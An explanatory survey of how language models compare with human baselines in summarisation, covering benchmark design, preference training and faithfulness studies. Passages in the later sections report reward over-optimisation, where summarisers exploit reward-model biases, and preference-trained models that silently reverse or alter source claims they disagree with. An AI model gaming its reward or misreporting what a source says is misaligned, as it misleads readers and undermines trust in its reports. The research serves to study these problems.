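# Superhuman performance of language models on summarisation, translation and association, and what it shows about general capability

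## What does it mean to call a language model superhuman at a task?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word. It writes by predicting one word after another, and after further training it can answer questions and summarise or translate documents. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Researchers compare these models with one another and with people on benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Many benchmarks come with a human baseline, the score that a stated group of people reached on the same test. Translation and summarisation benchmarks usually also have a reference, a translation or summary written by a person that serves as the standard for judging the machine's version.

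Models now match or beat human baselines on several language tasks, including summarising, translating and linking distant words, and people often call these results superhuman. The word is justified only if it means that a model scores higher than a particular group of people on a particular test. The same answers can go from superhuman to mediocre if the comparison group or the scoring method changes.

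### Which people?

IBM tested its chess computer Deep Blue against the champion Garry Kasparov, and later tested its question-answering system Watson against two star players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Language research has mostly compared models with people below that level. Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023) draw this contrast in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, and complain that researchers in natural language understanding (NLU) often estimate the human baseline naively or vaguely. Published comparisons use at least four groups: average people, non-experts with a little training, professionals, and the best performers.

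The most careful recent proposal for comparing systems with average people is Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It would test a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, and report the percentage of them that a system outperforms. Even a score at the 99th percentile would not show that a system is better than every human, because a practical sample is unlikely to contain the full range of human ability.

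Trained non-experts are usually crowdworkers, who do small paid jobs online and practise on a few examples before the test. Professionals do the task for a living. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, treats expert performance as often the most informative baseline, but warns that "expert" can be interpreted in many ways. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design and interpret experiments, uses the best human attempt at each task as its baseline. It recruited 24 researchers with directly relevant experience and paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. That is a demanding baseline by the field's standards, but it guarantees only that at least two people attempted each task, so "the best" may mean the better of two people rather than the best in the world, as Kasparov was at chess.

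Whether a model counts as superhuman at translation depends on which humans it is compared with. Suppose a model translates a news article from Finnish into Korean. The average adult reads no Finnish and writes no Korean, so any output with some connection to the article would beat theirs. Beating a bilingual amateur would be some evidence of skill, and beating a professional translator would bear on whether anyone should still hire one. The same translation might still lose to one that a celebrated translator had a month to write. Burnell and colleagues recommend comparing models with a representative sample of people, which makes sense for abilities that most adults share but would be nearly useless here.

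A model can also be superhuman in the number of languages it covers. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, tested models across 30 languages, with translation as one of five kinds of problem. Thirty languages make 870 directions of translation (30 × 29), and a hundred make 9,900. No person covers a hundred languages, so a model that does exceeds every human translator in breadth, even if it is worse than a competent professional in each single direction.

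Speed and cost also need to be treated separately from quality. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring response speed across all abilities but leave it out of their list of cognitive faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) gave nine language models the same labelling, ranking and similarity-rating tasks as human annotators. The models averaged 76.1% and the people 81.2%. Someone with a million texts to label might still sensibly use the models because they are cheaper, but that wouldn't make them better at labelling.

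### How the comparison gets its score

The most common scoring method is to give every item a fixed right answer and count the matches. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part and 40.7% used it alone. Fixed answers are easy to score and hard to dispute if the answer key is correct. But this method leaves out tasks with no single right answer, which include most writing.

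Benchmarks are also easily compromised, because complete test sets, including answers, have been online for years (*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, 2026), and a model may have seen them in training. Heaven (2023), in *Large language models aren't people*, reports an old but clear example. The engineer Horace He gave GPT-4, whose training text ended in 2021, programming problems from a competition website. It solved ten out of ten from before 2021 and none out of ten from after.

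Researchers often evaluate summaries and translations by blind preference, in which a judge sees a human text and a machine text without knowing which is which, and picks the better one. This removes prejudice for or against machines, but the judge can still miss errors. A judge who never reads the source will readily prefer a smooth mistranslation to an awkward but accurate translation. Preferences also don't measure how much better one text is than the other, so a model that wins 60% of the time may win narrowly and lose badly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* therefore asks evaluators who use human graders to report the graders' qualifications, whether they worked blind, and how far they agreed with each other.

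Counting errors is slower but more informative. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark, classify and weight each translation error. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is simpler. Annotators mark errors as minor or major, then score the text from 0 to 100. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, ranks systems by this kind of human judgement. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi et al., 2025) reports that professional annotators used MQM for two language pairs and ESA for the rest.

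An error count gives no credit for merits beyond correctness, so a flat but correct translation can outrank a vivid one with a single mistake. Averaging can also hide serious errors. One reversed negation in a thousand good sentences barely changes the mean, however much it harms a reader who relies on that sentence. The WMT organisers (2025) worry about flaws being "hidden in the average" and run separate test suites to look for specific problems.

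Finally, a program can compute a distance between texts or words. Some creativity tests measure how far apart in meaning a person's or a model's chosen words are. In translation, the program usually compares the machine's output with a human reference. The older metric BLEU, for example, counts overlapping runs of words. This kind of scoring can't show that a machine translation is better than the reference, because the reference gets full marks by construction and a translation that improves on it loses marks for being different.

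Developers can also optimise a system for the metric used to score it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that its automatic scores may favour systems that generate several candidate translations and use an automatic quality measure to choose among them. The WMT25 organisers gave the later human evaluation precedence over this ranking.

### SuperGLUE and SQuAD

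Fixed-answer tests produced the first famous cases of models outscoring people. GLUE, a set of nine English language-understanding tasks, was little more than a year old in July 2019 when the best system scored 88.4 against a human estimate of 87.1. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) specified that the systems had passed "non-expert humans", and noted that systems reached only 0.42 on GLUE's diagnostic set, where people averaged 0.80. So they built a harder benchmark, SuperGLUE, with eight main tasks and two diagnostic sets. They chose tasks that most college-educated English speakers could solve and excluded any that required specialist knowledge. Their best model scored 71.5 against a human estimate of 89.8, and they expected the gap to be hard to close.

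By 2023 the human baseline had fallen to eighth place on the SuperGLUE leaderboard. The table uses figures from Tedeschi and colleagues to compare the human scores with the highest score among the top five systems. It also shows how much of each test the people took.

| Task | What it tests | People | Best system | Items people answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | yes/no questions about a passage | 89.0 | 92.4 | 100 of 3,245 |
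| CB | whether a text supports a claim embedded in it | 95.8 | 98.6 | 100 of 250 |
| COPA | choosing a cause or an effect | 100.0 | 99.4 | 100 of 500 |
| MultiRC | questions that draw on several sentences | 81.8 | 89.6 | 166 of 166 |
| ReCoRD | the missing name in a question about a news story | 91.7 | 96.4 | 10,000 of 10,000 |
| RTE | whether one text implies another | 93.6 | 96.0 | 500 of 3,000 |
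| WiC | whether a word has the same sense twice | 80.0 | 77.7 | 300 of 1,400 |
| WSC | what a pronoun refers to | 100.0 | 98.6 | 146 of 146 |
| AX-g | pronouns and gender (diagnostic) | 99.3 | 100.0 | 100 of 356 |
| AX-b | implication, broad coverage (diagnostic) | 76.6 | 72.9 | 100 of 1,104 |

Systems outscored humans on six of the ten tasks. They also did so on SQuAD, a reading test in which the reader highlights the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph. Their lead in exact-match accuracy was 8.3 points on the original version and 4.1 points on SQuAD2.0, which adds questions with no answer in the text.

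The human scores that models are compared with were measured in different ways. For six of its tasks, SuperGLUE hired crowdworkers at $23.75 an hour, gave them thirty practice examples, kept those who did at least as well as the median worker, and took a majority vote of five. The other four scores came from earlier papers, which used their own procedures. ReCoRD used 2,257 crowdworkers, who earned $3.60 an hour on average. MultiRC used four native speakers, whose pay is unrecorded. WiC averaged individual scores, so its human score represents a typical person, whereas RTE's represents the majority vote of five people. The original SQuAD scored one worker's answer against the other workers' answers, so a careful reader's answer could count as an error because the others had highlighted slightly different phrases.

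Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that low pay depressed some human scores, which is plausible but a conjecture. The small samples are a clearer problem. With a hundred items, a score of 89 has a margin of error of about six points either way, which is larger than the systems' 3.4-point lead on BoolQ.

Some of the official answers are also questionable. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is yes. A MultiRC item about an art collector who died at 81 accepts "At the age of 81" and rejects "81". Tedeschi and colleagues put six WiC items to 25 people at a language-technology conference in Copenhagen, and the majority disagreed with the official answer on three of them. A system trained on similar data may outscore people on such items by picking up the habits of those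 who made the data, but that is superhuman only in an uninteresting sense. The CB task is open to the same problem, because its statements are mostly true when their wording appears intact in the text and false when something like "don't think" stands in front of them. A system can learn that pattern without working out what the speaker believes.

There is some direct evidence that such items lowered people's scores. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019), which supplied the GLUE human baseline, also looked at only the items on which all five annotators agreed. Tedeschi and colleagues report that the gap between people and systems widened on those items by more than three points on average.

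Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that there was no real evidence for superhuman language understanding in 2023, and that without properly run comparisons nobody could claim the opposite either. That seems right, though their objections weaken some results much more than others. The systems' lead on BoolQ could be luck. On MultiRC, people and systems answered the same items, and it would take many wrong answer keys to explain a lead of nearly eight points. Newer systems have long since replaced those in the table, but the human scores are still flawed.

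### Building a better baseline

Later work has studied the human side of the comparison. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 120 people answer two-choice questions about pictures, drawn from 960 items in ten existing benchmarks, and varied only how people saw them. In the hardest condition, a picture appeared for 80 milliseconds and the question came afterwards. In the easiest, people read the question first and looked at the picture for as long as they liked. Accuracy among the online participants rose from 66.9% in the hardest condition to 81.0% in the easiest. With the models unchanged, 13 of the 20 tested beat people in the hardest condition and six did in the easiest.

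Most published baselines don't include enough detail to show which kind they are. Kang and colleagues audited 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of this kind. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, more than a quarter gave a human score without the number of participants, and only one stated a time limit. They recommend that people and models get the same items, answer options and scoring, that people see the question first and take their time, and that researchers publish the conditions in full. They describe the result as a standard reference, not a ceiling on human ability. Many of the items that participants missed involved small details in large images, which they could not enlarge.

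*STREAM (ChemBio)* addresses similar concerns with a reporting rule. At a minimum, a report with a human baseline must give the number of participants, their qualifications, their scores, how long they had and which tools they could use. For full credit, it must also explain how the evaluators recruited and motivated them, how long a typical question took, and the statistical uncertainty of the scores. It asks for these details because people, like models, underperform when evaluators make no effort to get their best work. In safety testing, a human baseline collected without that effort makes a model look more dangerous than it is. Burnell and colleagues likewise want people and models to have identical instructions and tools, though they ask for representative adults where *STREAM (ChemBio)* tends to favour experts. Comparing a system with representative adults shows where it falls within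 the general population, while comparing it with experts tests whether it reaches the level of people who know the subject.

A comparison with people also depends on how much those people agree with one another. *HUME* compared people with 13 embedding models, programs that turn texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The best model averaged 80.1, and people came fourth with 77.6. *HUME* reports that models often scored well above people on datasets where the annotators disagreed with one another. When naming the emotion in a text, people scored 45.8 and agreed only fairly well. A model that outscores people on such a task may just have learned one set of labelling habits. On Arabic sentiment, by contrast, people scored 95.0 and the best model 77.5. The human scores come from only two annotators for each English task and one for each of the others,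 all of them men aged 20 to 35 who worked in language technology. Even so, the advice to treat a low human score as a possible fault in the test is sound.

A comparison can also be unfair to the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies to models an old distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, what shows on a given occasion. A model may fail a test because of the prompt's format, just as a child may fail one because she misunderstood the wording. People often get instructions and practice trials where a model gets only the question, so a fair baseline needs to give both the same help.

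### What a win is evidence of

Even if a comparison tests the right people, pays them properly, gives them the same items as the model and uses a sound answer key, the test may still lack construct validity, meaning that it may not measure the ability it is named after in the population taking it. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They judge it a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions. Claims about "logical reasoning" based on it need more support, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic. Only about half of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence that they measured what they were meant to.

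The population matters because most tests of ability were designed for people. The psychologist Taylor Webb and his colleagues wanted to try GPT-3 on Raven's matrices, a standard puzzle in which the test-taker works out the pattern in a grid of shapes. They recoded the shapes as numbers, which let GPT-3 attempt the puzzles and meant nobody could suspect that it had seen them before. But Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, objected in Heaven's article that the recoding removed the visual part of the problem, so solving the number version was not the same as solving Raven's. The reasons for recoding were sound, and so is her objection. GPT-3 did well on the number puzzles, but the name of the human test no longer reliably indicated which ability they measured.

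A result that survives these checks establishes narrow superiority, meaning that the model is better than a stated group of people at one task or a small family of tasks. Whether many such results would amount to general intelligence depends on how the term is defined and on further argument. The purest example of narrow superiority is probably next-word prediction, the task that language models learn first. In *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, Oh and Linzen (2025) argue that current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers can because of their vast training data, long-term memory of that data and stronger short-term memory. Psychologists had hoped to use the models to explain how people read, since readers also predict the next word. But as the models improved at prediction, they became worse at explaining reading behaviour, and Oh and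 Linzen now want models with more humanlike memories.

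## Do language models summarise better than people?

Two good summaries of the same article may have no sentences in common, so almost every comparison between models and people relies on somebody's judgement. Some studies measure which summary judges prefer, and others measure faithfulness, the degree to which a summary contains only what its source supports. Judges began to prefer models' summaries in 2020, though the human-written summaries in those comparisons were fairly weak. Models' results on faithfulness are less consistent, and people did better on both measures in the largest recent comparison, from 2026.

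### Learning from human preferences

The first well-known win is now dated, because its models were tiny by current standards. Developers had usually trained summarisers to imitate human summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) saw two problems with this. Such training penalises an invented fact no more than an odd choice of synonym, and it teaches a model to copy bad human summaries as well as good ones. They wanted to train a model on people's judgements of quality instead.

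The researchers took their material from Reddit, a discussion website where writers of long posts often add a short summary marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"). They kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained a model to imitate these summaries and then improved it in three steps.

Paid labellers read a post with two summaries of it and picked the better one. Versions of the model wrote some of the summaries, and the people who posted wrote others. The published dataset holds 64,832 of these comparisons.

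Next they trained a reward model, a language model altered so that it outputs a single number, r(x, y), for the quality of summary y of post x. If y₁ is the summary that the labeller chose and y₂ the one that the labeller rejected, training tries to reduce this loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here it converts the gap between two summaries' scores into the predicted probability that a person will prefer the first. If the reward model scores the chosen summary one point higher than the rejected one, it gives the labeller's choice a probability of 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen summary one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss rises to 1.31.

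Finally they used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The summariser wrote a summary, the reward model scored it, and the summariser's total reward was:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the summary, π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original imitation-trained model assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty for differing from the original model. If the new model assigns a summary 100 times the probability that the original did, the penalty is 4.6β. The penalty discourages the new model from using the same pattern for every post, and keeps its summaries close to the kind that the reward model was trained to score.

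Labellers preferred the summaries of a preference-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a language model) to the posters' own 61% of the time. For an imitation-trained model ten times its size, the figure was 43%. A preference-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters did even better, partly because its summaries were longer. After the researchers corrected for length, labellers still preferred its summaries about 65% of the time. They gave its summaries a perfect score for overall quality on 45% of posts, against 23% for the human summaries.

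The human baseline, though, consisted of short summaries that Reddit users had written quickly for strangers. Nobody had hired these users to summarise or given them instructions, so the result shows that a model could write better summaries than people who were writing casually.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising a summariser too strongly for its reward. Using an earlier version of the reward model, they trained summarisers with different penalties to vary the amount of optimisation. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with summaries people liked less. Even the finished reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while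 human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. A summariser trained on a reward model also learns the ways in which that model differs from human preferences.

General-purpose models took a little longer to match human writers. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022), evaluators preferred GPT-3's summaries to human ones 19% of the time and those of InstructGPT, its instruction-following successor, 35% of the time. A model trained on summaries improved using people's written comments on just 100 samples reached 51%, about even with the human writers.

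### News, source code and medical records

By 2023 models regularly outscored the human references in the standard news datasets, but this meant less than it seemed to, because the references in CNN/DM and XSUM were not written as self-contained summaries. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) examined where the references came from. CNN/DM uses the bullet-point highlights on the CNN and *Daily Mail* websites. XSUM uses the bold opening of a BBC article as the summary and the rest of the article as the source, so the summary can easily contain a fact that the source lacks.

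Paid annotators judged only 37% of the reference summaries in XSUM faithful to the article, and 84% of those in CNN/DM. For summaries by Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, the figures were 97% and 99%. Stiennon and colleagues had already noticed that their labellers preferred an article's first three sentences to its CNN/DM reference. A model that beats these references is mostly beating summaries that were collected by a shortcut.

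To give the model stronger competition, Zhang and colleagues recruited six freelance writers with experience of blog posts, landing pages or product descriptions. They chose the writers through a trial round and paid them $4 for each article, which took 12 to 15 minutes to summarise. The writers summarised 100 news articles in about 50 words each, and the researchers had the model write summaries of the same length. Six judges then compared 100 pairs of summaries blind.

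Overall, the judges liked a 2022 model's summaries of short news articles as much as those by competent freelance writers. But the judges hardly agreed with one another, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Each judge had a fairly stable preference for the model or for the writers, and these preferences balanced out across the group. The two styles were very different. The stretches of text that the model copied from the article averaged 12.1 words, against 2.07 for the writers, who paraphrased more and never copied a whole sentence. One judge had also written summaries for the study, paraphrasing loosely like the other writers, and still preferred the model's version 57% of the time.

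Pu, Gao and Wan (2023) drew a much bolder conclusion in *Summarization is (Almost) Dead*, suggesting that most conventional research on summarisation was no longer necessary. They tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on summarising single news articles, groups of articles, dialogues and computer code, and on writing summaries in a different language from the source. Each task had 50 samples, all more recent than the models' training data. Two graduate students per task compared the summaries in pairs, and they preferred the models' summaries to the human references on all five tasks. In a separate check, annotators found 43 hallucinations (statements that the source contradicts or doesn't contain) in GPT-4's summaries and 151 in the human ones.

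The counts for single tasks are less impressive. The human references contained 62 hallucinations on groups of articles, against GPT-4's 5, and 46 on code, against 9. On cross-lingual summaries the counts were nearly equal, at 15 and 16. Most of the extra human errors were additions from outside the source (73% of the human hallucinations on groups of articles and 89% on code). These additions may be true, since a journalist who knows a story will mention facts that the supplied articles leave out.

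The news and dialogue references were built in the same way as CNN/DM and similar datasets, so they probably inherited the faults that Zhang and colleagues had described. The cross-lingual references were partly machine-made, because Pu and colleagues ran English references through Google Translate and had a graduate student correct the result. With two judges per task and references like these, the study supports the modest claim that GPT-4 wrote better summaries than the references then used as a standard.

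Medicine offers a better test because the human writers were professionals. *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with medical experts on three tasks: condensing the findings of a radiology report into its conclusion, shortening a patient's question, and listing a hospital patient's problems from a doctor's notes. Five radiologists judged the first task and five hospital physicians judged the other two, comparing 100 pairs of summaries per task without being told who wrote which. The judges preferred the model's summary 36% of the time and the expert's 19% of the time, and rated the two equal 45% of the time.

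GPT-4 also made fewer errors than the experts. It misread an ambiguity in 6% of samples, got a fact wrong in 2% and invented something in 5%, compared with 9%, 4% and 12% for the experts. In one case, a physician assumed that the model had invented a urinary tract infection that the patient's notes didn't support, but the expert had invented it.

This is real evidence that GPT-4 outperformed professionals, but the comparison has limits. The experts had written many of the summaries during routine care, presumably with other patients waiting, so the baseline reflects ordinary working conditions. GPT-4 was given worked examples from the same dataset, chosen for their similarity to the case at hand. The inputs were also short, with radiology reports averaging 52 to 160 tokens, depending on the dataset, and hospital notes averaging about 1,000. The researchers left conversations between doctors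 and patients out of the physicians' comparison because reading them in bulk was too unwieldy.

*Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a 2025 review, disputes the claim that the model outperformed the experts. It argues that the quality of a clinical summary depends on its reader and purpose, which a study has to define first. This is a fair objection to the word "outperform", though it would apply equally if the experts had done better.

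Other medical results vary widely. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting such studies, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. It also cites a review of 30 studies, of which only two tested a model on data from another institution or population and only one analysed the risks to patients. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* (2026) compared model and human summaries of an expert consensus on knee rehabilitation. Its result doesn't establish that the two are equally good, but it fits the general pattern of models matching medical experts on compact, well-organised texts.

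### A regulator's trial and the summaries of science

Models had one of their worst results on real office documents. In 2024 Australia's corporate regulator, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), had Amazon test whether a model could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* cites a report by the news site Crikey that the model did worse than people "in every way". According to Riotact (2024), ASIC's assessors thought the model often missed nuance and context, and that its summaries might create extra work because staff would have to check them.

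The headlines overstated what the trial could show. It used five submissions and one model, which FST Media's *ASIC’s GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* identifies as Llama 2, an open model from Meta that was already well behind the best. According to Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial*, Amazon cautioned that other models might perform differently. The trial is a reasonable guide only to how Llama 2 performed on long policy submissions in early 2024.

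In a larger study, *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) found a subtler problem in much better models, whose summaries sometimes drew broader conclusions than the source. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific papers and abstracts from ten models and looked for three kinds of broadening. A summary might drop the limits on who took part, so that a result about certain patients becomes a statement about patients in general. It might also change a finding from the past tense to the present, or turn a description into advice.

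The comparison also included *NEJM Journal Watch* summaries of 100 of the papers, written by medical experts for other doctors. The models' summaries differed significantly from the original papers in how often they made broad claims, but the experts' summaries did not. With GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek pooled, the odds of a broad claim (the number of summaries with one, divided by the number without) were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. The odds were between about 2 and 6.5 times as high as the experts' in four runs of GPT-4 Turbo, 17 times as high for ChatGPT-4o and 29 times as high for DeepSeek, though the last two estimates are rough.

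All ten models also summarised 100 medical journal abstracts, 20% of which contained a broad claim. The table lists the share of summaries that contained one, first with a plain request and then with an explicit instruction to avoid inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| *Older models* | | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
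| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested |
| *Newer models* | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Most newer models made broad claims more often than older ones. Asking for accuracy also made broad claims more common, except with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarising because none of its versions differed significantly from the abstracts in the frequency of broad claims. Even so, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made such claims twice as often as the abstracts did, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

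Some of these changes look harmless. One abstract reported that bariatric surgery "was associated" with less cancer among adults with obesity, and DeepSeek wrote that it "is associated". Only a very alert reader would come away with a different belief. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) tells its annotators to accept broader wording as faithful if it preserves the original information. Many of these tense changes would pass under that rule.

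One trial found that two particular doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 summarised this by saying that dulaglutide is an effective and safe treatment option for them, although the trial's quoted conclusion didn't mention safety. Even so, the rates in the table probably exaggerate how often a summary misleads anyone. The comparison with human experts still holds, because the same rules applied to both.

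### How a preferred summary can be less faithful

Readers may prefer a summary that is less faithful to its source. Suppose a hospital ran a trial with 60 nurses on night shifts, and those who took a 20-minute nap made fewer charting errors over the next four hours, but not over the whole shift. One summary reads, "Short naps cut errors on night shifts, so hospitals should schedule them." Another reads, "In a trial with 60 nurses at one hospital, those who napped for 20 minutes made fewer charting errors for four hours, though not over the whole shift."

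Many readers would prefer the first summary because it is shorter, easier to follow and includes practical advice. But it is wrong about the main result, since the nurses who napped made no fewer errors over the shift. Someone who sees only the two summaries has no way to notice the mistake. A judge who has read the trial report might notice it and still choose the first summary, because a single vote has to cover clarity, length, usefulness and accuracy, and the first summary is better on most of those.

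Peters and Chin-Yee hypothesise that people who rate models' answers during training tend to reward confident, widely applicable ones and mark down hedged or complicated ones. If so, models trained on these ratings will learn to drop hedges. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compared how laypeople, scientists and models interpret unqualified claims such as "parental warmth is protective", raises another possible explanation, that models treat such claims as more credible than people do.

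There is now more direct evidence that preference training affects faithfulness, from a different kind of text. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of short reports. The two reports in a pair were identical except for the main claim, which in one version agreed with what models believe and in the other contradicted it. Each report presented its claim as the conclusion of a large study by several institutions. The models had to summarise it, and a faithful summary would report the claim as written, with a separate disclaimer if necessary. The measure was a simple difference:

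faithfulness gap = share of faithful summaries when the model agrees − share when it disagrees

Every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap and reported the unwelcome claim faithfully only 66.7% of the time.

Some of the models were open, with published versions from each stage of training, which let the researchers see where the gap came from. In the 70-billion-parameter Tulu-3, the gap was 4.2 points before preference training and 31.2 points after it. This training used direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without the separate reward model that Stiennon and colleagues had needed. On reports with false or biased claims about health, science or social groups, the share of Tulu-3's summaries that were faithful fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, and the share that reported the opposite of the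 source, with no sign of a change, rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

Much of the gap probably arose because Tulu-3 had learned to avoid spreading harmful claims, which is different from learning to please readers with smooth prose. But when Zahraei and colleagues trained their own model without the safety data, preference training still added 11.5 points to the gap.

A percentage like Claude's also hides differences that matter to a reader. On the same kinds of false or biased claims, Claude refused to write a summary in 46.6% of cases and reversed the meaning in 1.3%. A refusal is inconvenient but doesn't misinform the reader. The experiment had no human baseline, and a human editor might well refuse to summarise a fake study with a dangerous conclusion, so it cannot show that people would be more faithful. It does show that a model that can summarise accurately can stop doing so, after preference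 training, for texts it disagrees with.

### Are newer models more faithful?

Language models seem to avoid outright invention, at least with short texts and specific questions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on questions about research papers on microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers each. The smaller GPT-5 Nano produced seven, mostly by misunderstanding the papers' methods. All the models left things out, and Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most.

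In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), human evaluators scored GPT-5 highest of five systems for faithfulness, at 4.42 out of 5, but lowest for conciseness, at 3.17. The most concise system scored 4.42 for conciseness but had the lowest faithfulness score, 3.98, and left out a lot of important content. A language model judge gave all five systems between 4.96 and 4.99 for faithfulness, so its scores did not reflect the differences that people found. This is a reason to distrust any report of near-perfect faithfulness that relies only on a model's judgement.

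*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) tested models that answer or summarise from supplied documents and concluded that hallucinations "remain frequent and problematic, even in leading LLMs".

Newer and larger models don't necessarily avoid the subtler kinds of unfaithfulness. In the tests by Zahraei and colleagues, the gap grew with size, from 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 26.1 for the 70-billion version. Asking the larger version to reason step by step first widened the gap to 40.7. A larger model has stronger expectations about the world, which help it avoid mistakes but can also conflict with more of what a source says. Developers seem to have reduced invention faster than they have reduced the tendency to adjust a source's claims.

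### The 2026 comparison with people

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), whose title is a reply to Pu and colleagues, is the most extensive test of recent models against human writers. It compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 with human references on five kinds of material: Chinese web novels, scientific papers rewritten for the public, groups of news articles about the same event, videos of research talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages.

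The judges were 167 crowdworkers, selected from 787 candidates because their ratings of 20 samples tracked those of an expert with a relevant doctorate. For each of 1,820 source texts, three judges read the text and six unlabelled summaries, scored every summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and then ranked all six.

The judges clearly preferred the human summaries, ranking them above a given model's between 66% and 90% of the time, depending on the model and the material. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher on coherence, by 0.13 to 0.25 points. The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, so extra length doesn't explain their higher informativeness scores.

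GPT-4 beat human summarisers in 2023, yet better models have since lost to them. Liu and colleagues blame the earlier method, arguing that judges who give only an overall preference reward fluency and overlook missing content. That can't be the whole explanation, because their own judges also ranked the summaries overall and preferred the human ones. Scoring informativeness and faithfulness first may have made these judges more attentive to both. But the human summaries were also much better. They included official summaries of EU laws and editors' synopses of novels, whereas the earlier ones were recycled bullet points.

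The scores also depended on how errors were counted. A check that counts every statement missing from the source as an error penalises a writer who adds true and helpful background. On the popular-science texts, human summaries scored below the models' average under this rule, but their scores recovered once the researchers checked claims against outside knowledge. Using outside knowledge is better for readers who want to understand a discovery, but not for those who want to know what a document contains. A strict definition of faithfulness also requires checking against the source alone.

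Some of the references had advantages that no summariser shares. For a research talk, the reference was the paper's abstract, written by scientists who knew far more about the work than the video contained. Models might also have seen the published references in training, so Liu and colleagues had 81 crowdworkers write new summaries. The human lead then grew on all five kinds of material. This is surprising, because freelance writers only matched a much weaker model in 2023. One possible reason is that the crowdworkers met the same entry requirements as the judges. The researchers had selected both groups for sharing an expert's idea of a good summary, so the crowdworkers may have written the kind of summary the judges like.

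The models got one standard prompt for each kind of material. Different instructions narrowed the human lead slightly but did not remove it. The human win rate on faithfulness fell from 68% to 65% when the models first listed a text's main claims, and to 64% when they checked and revised their drafts.

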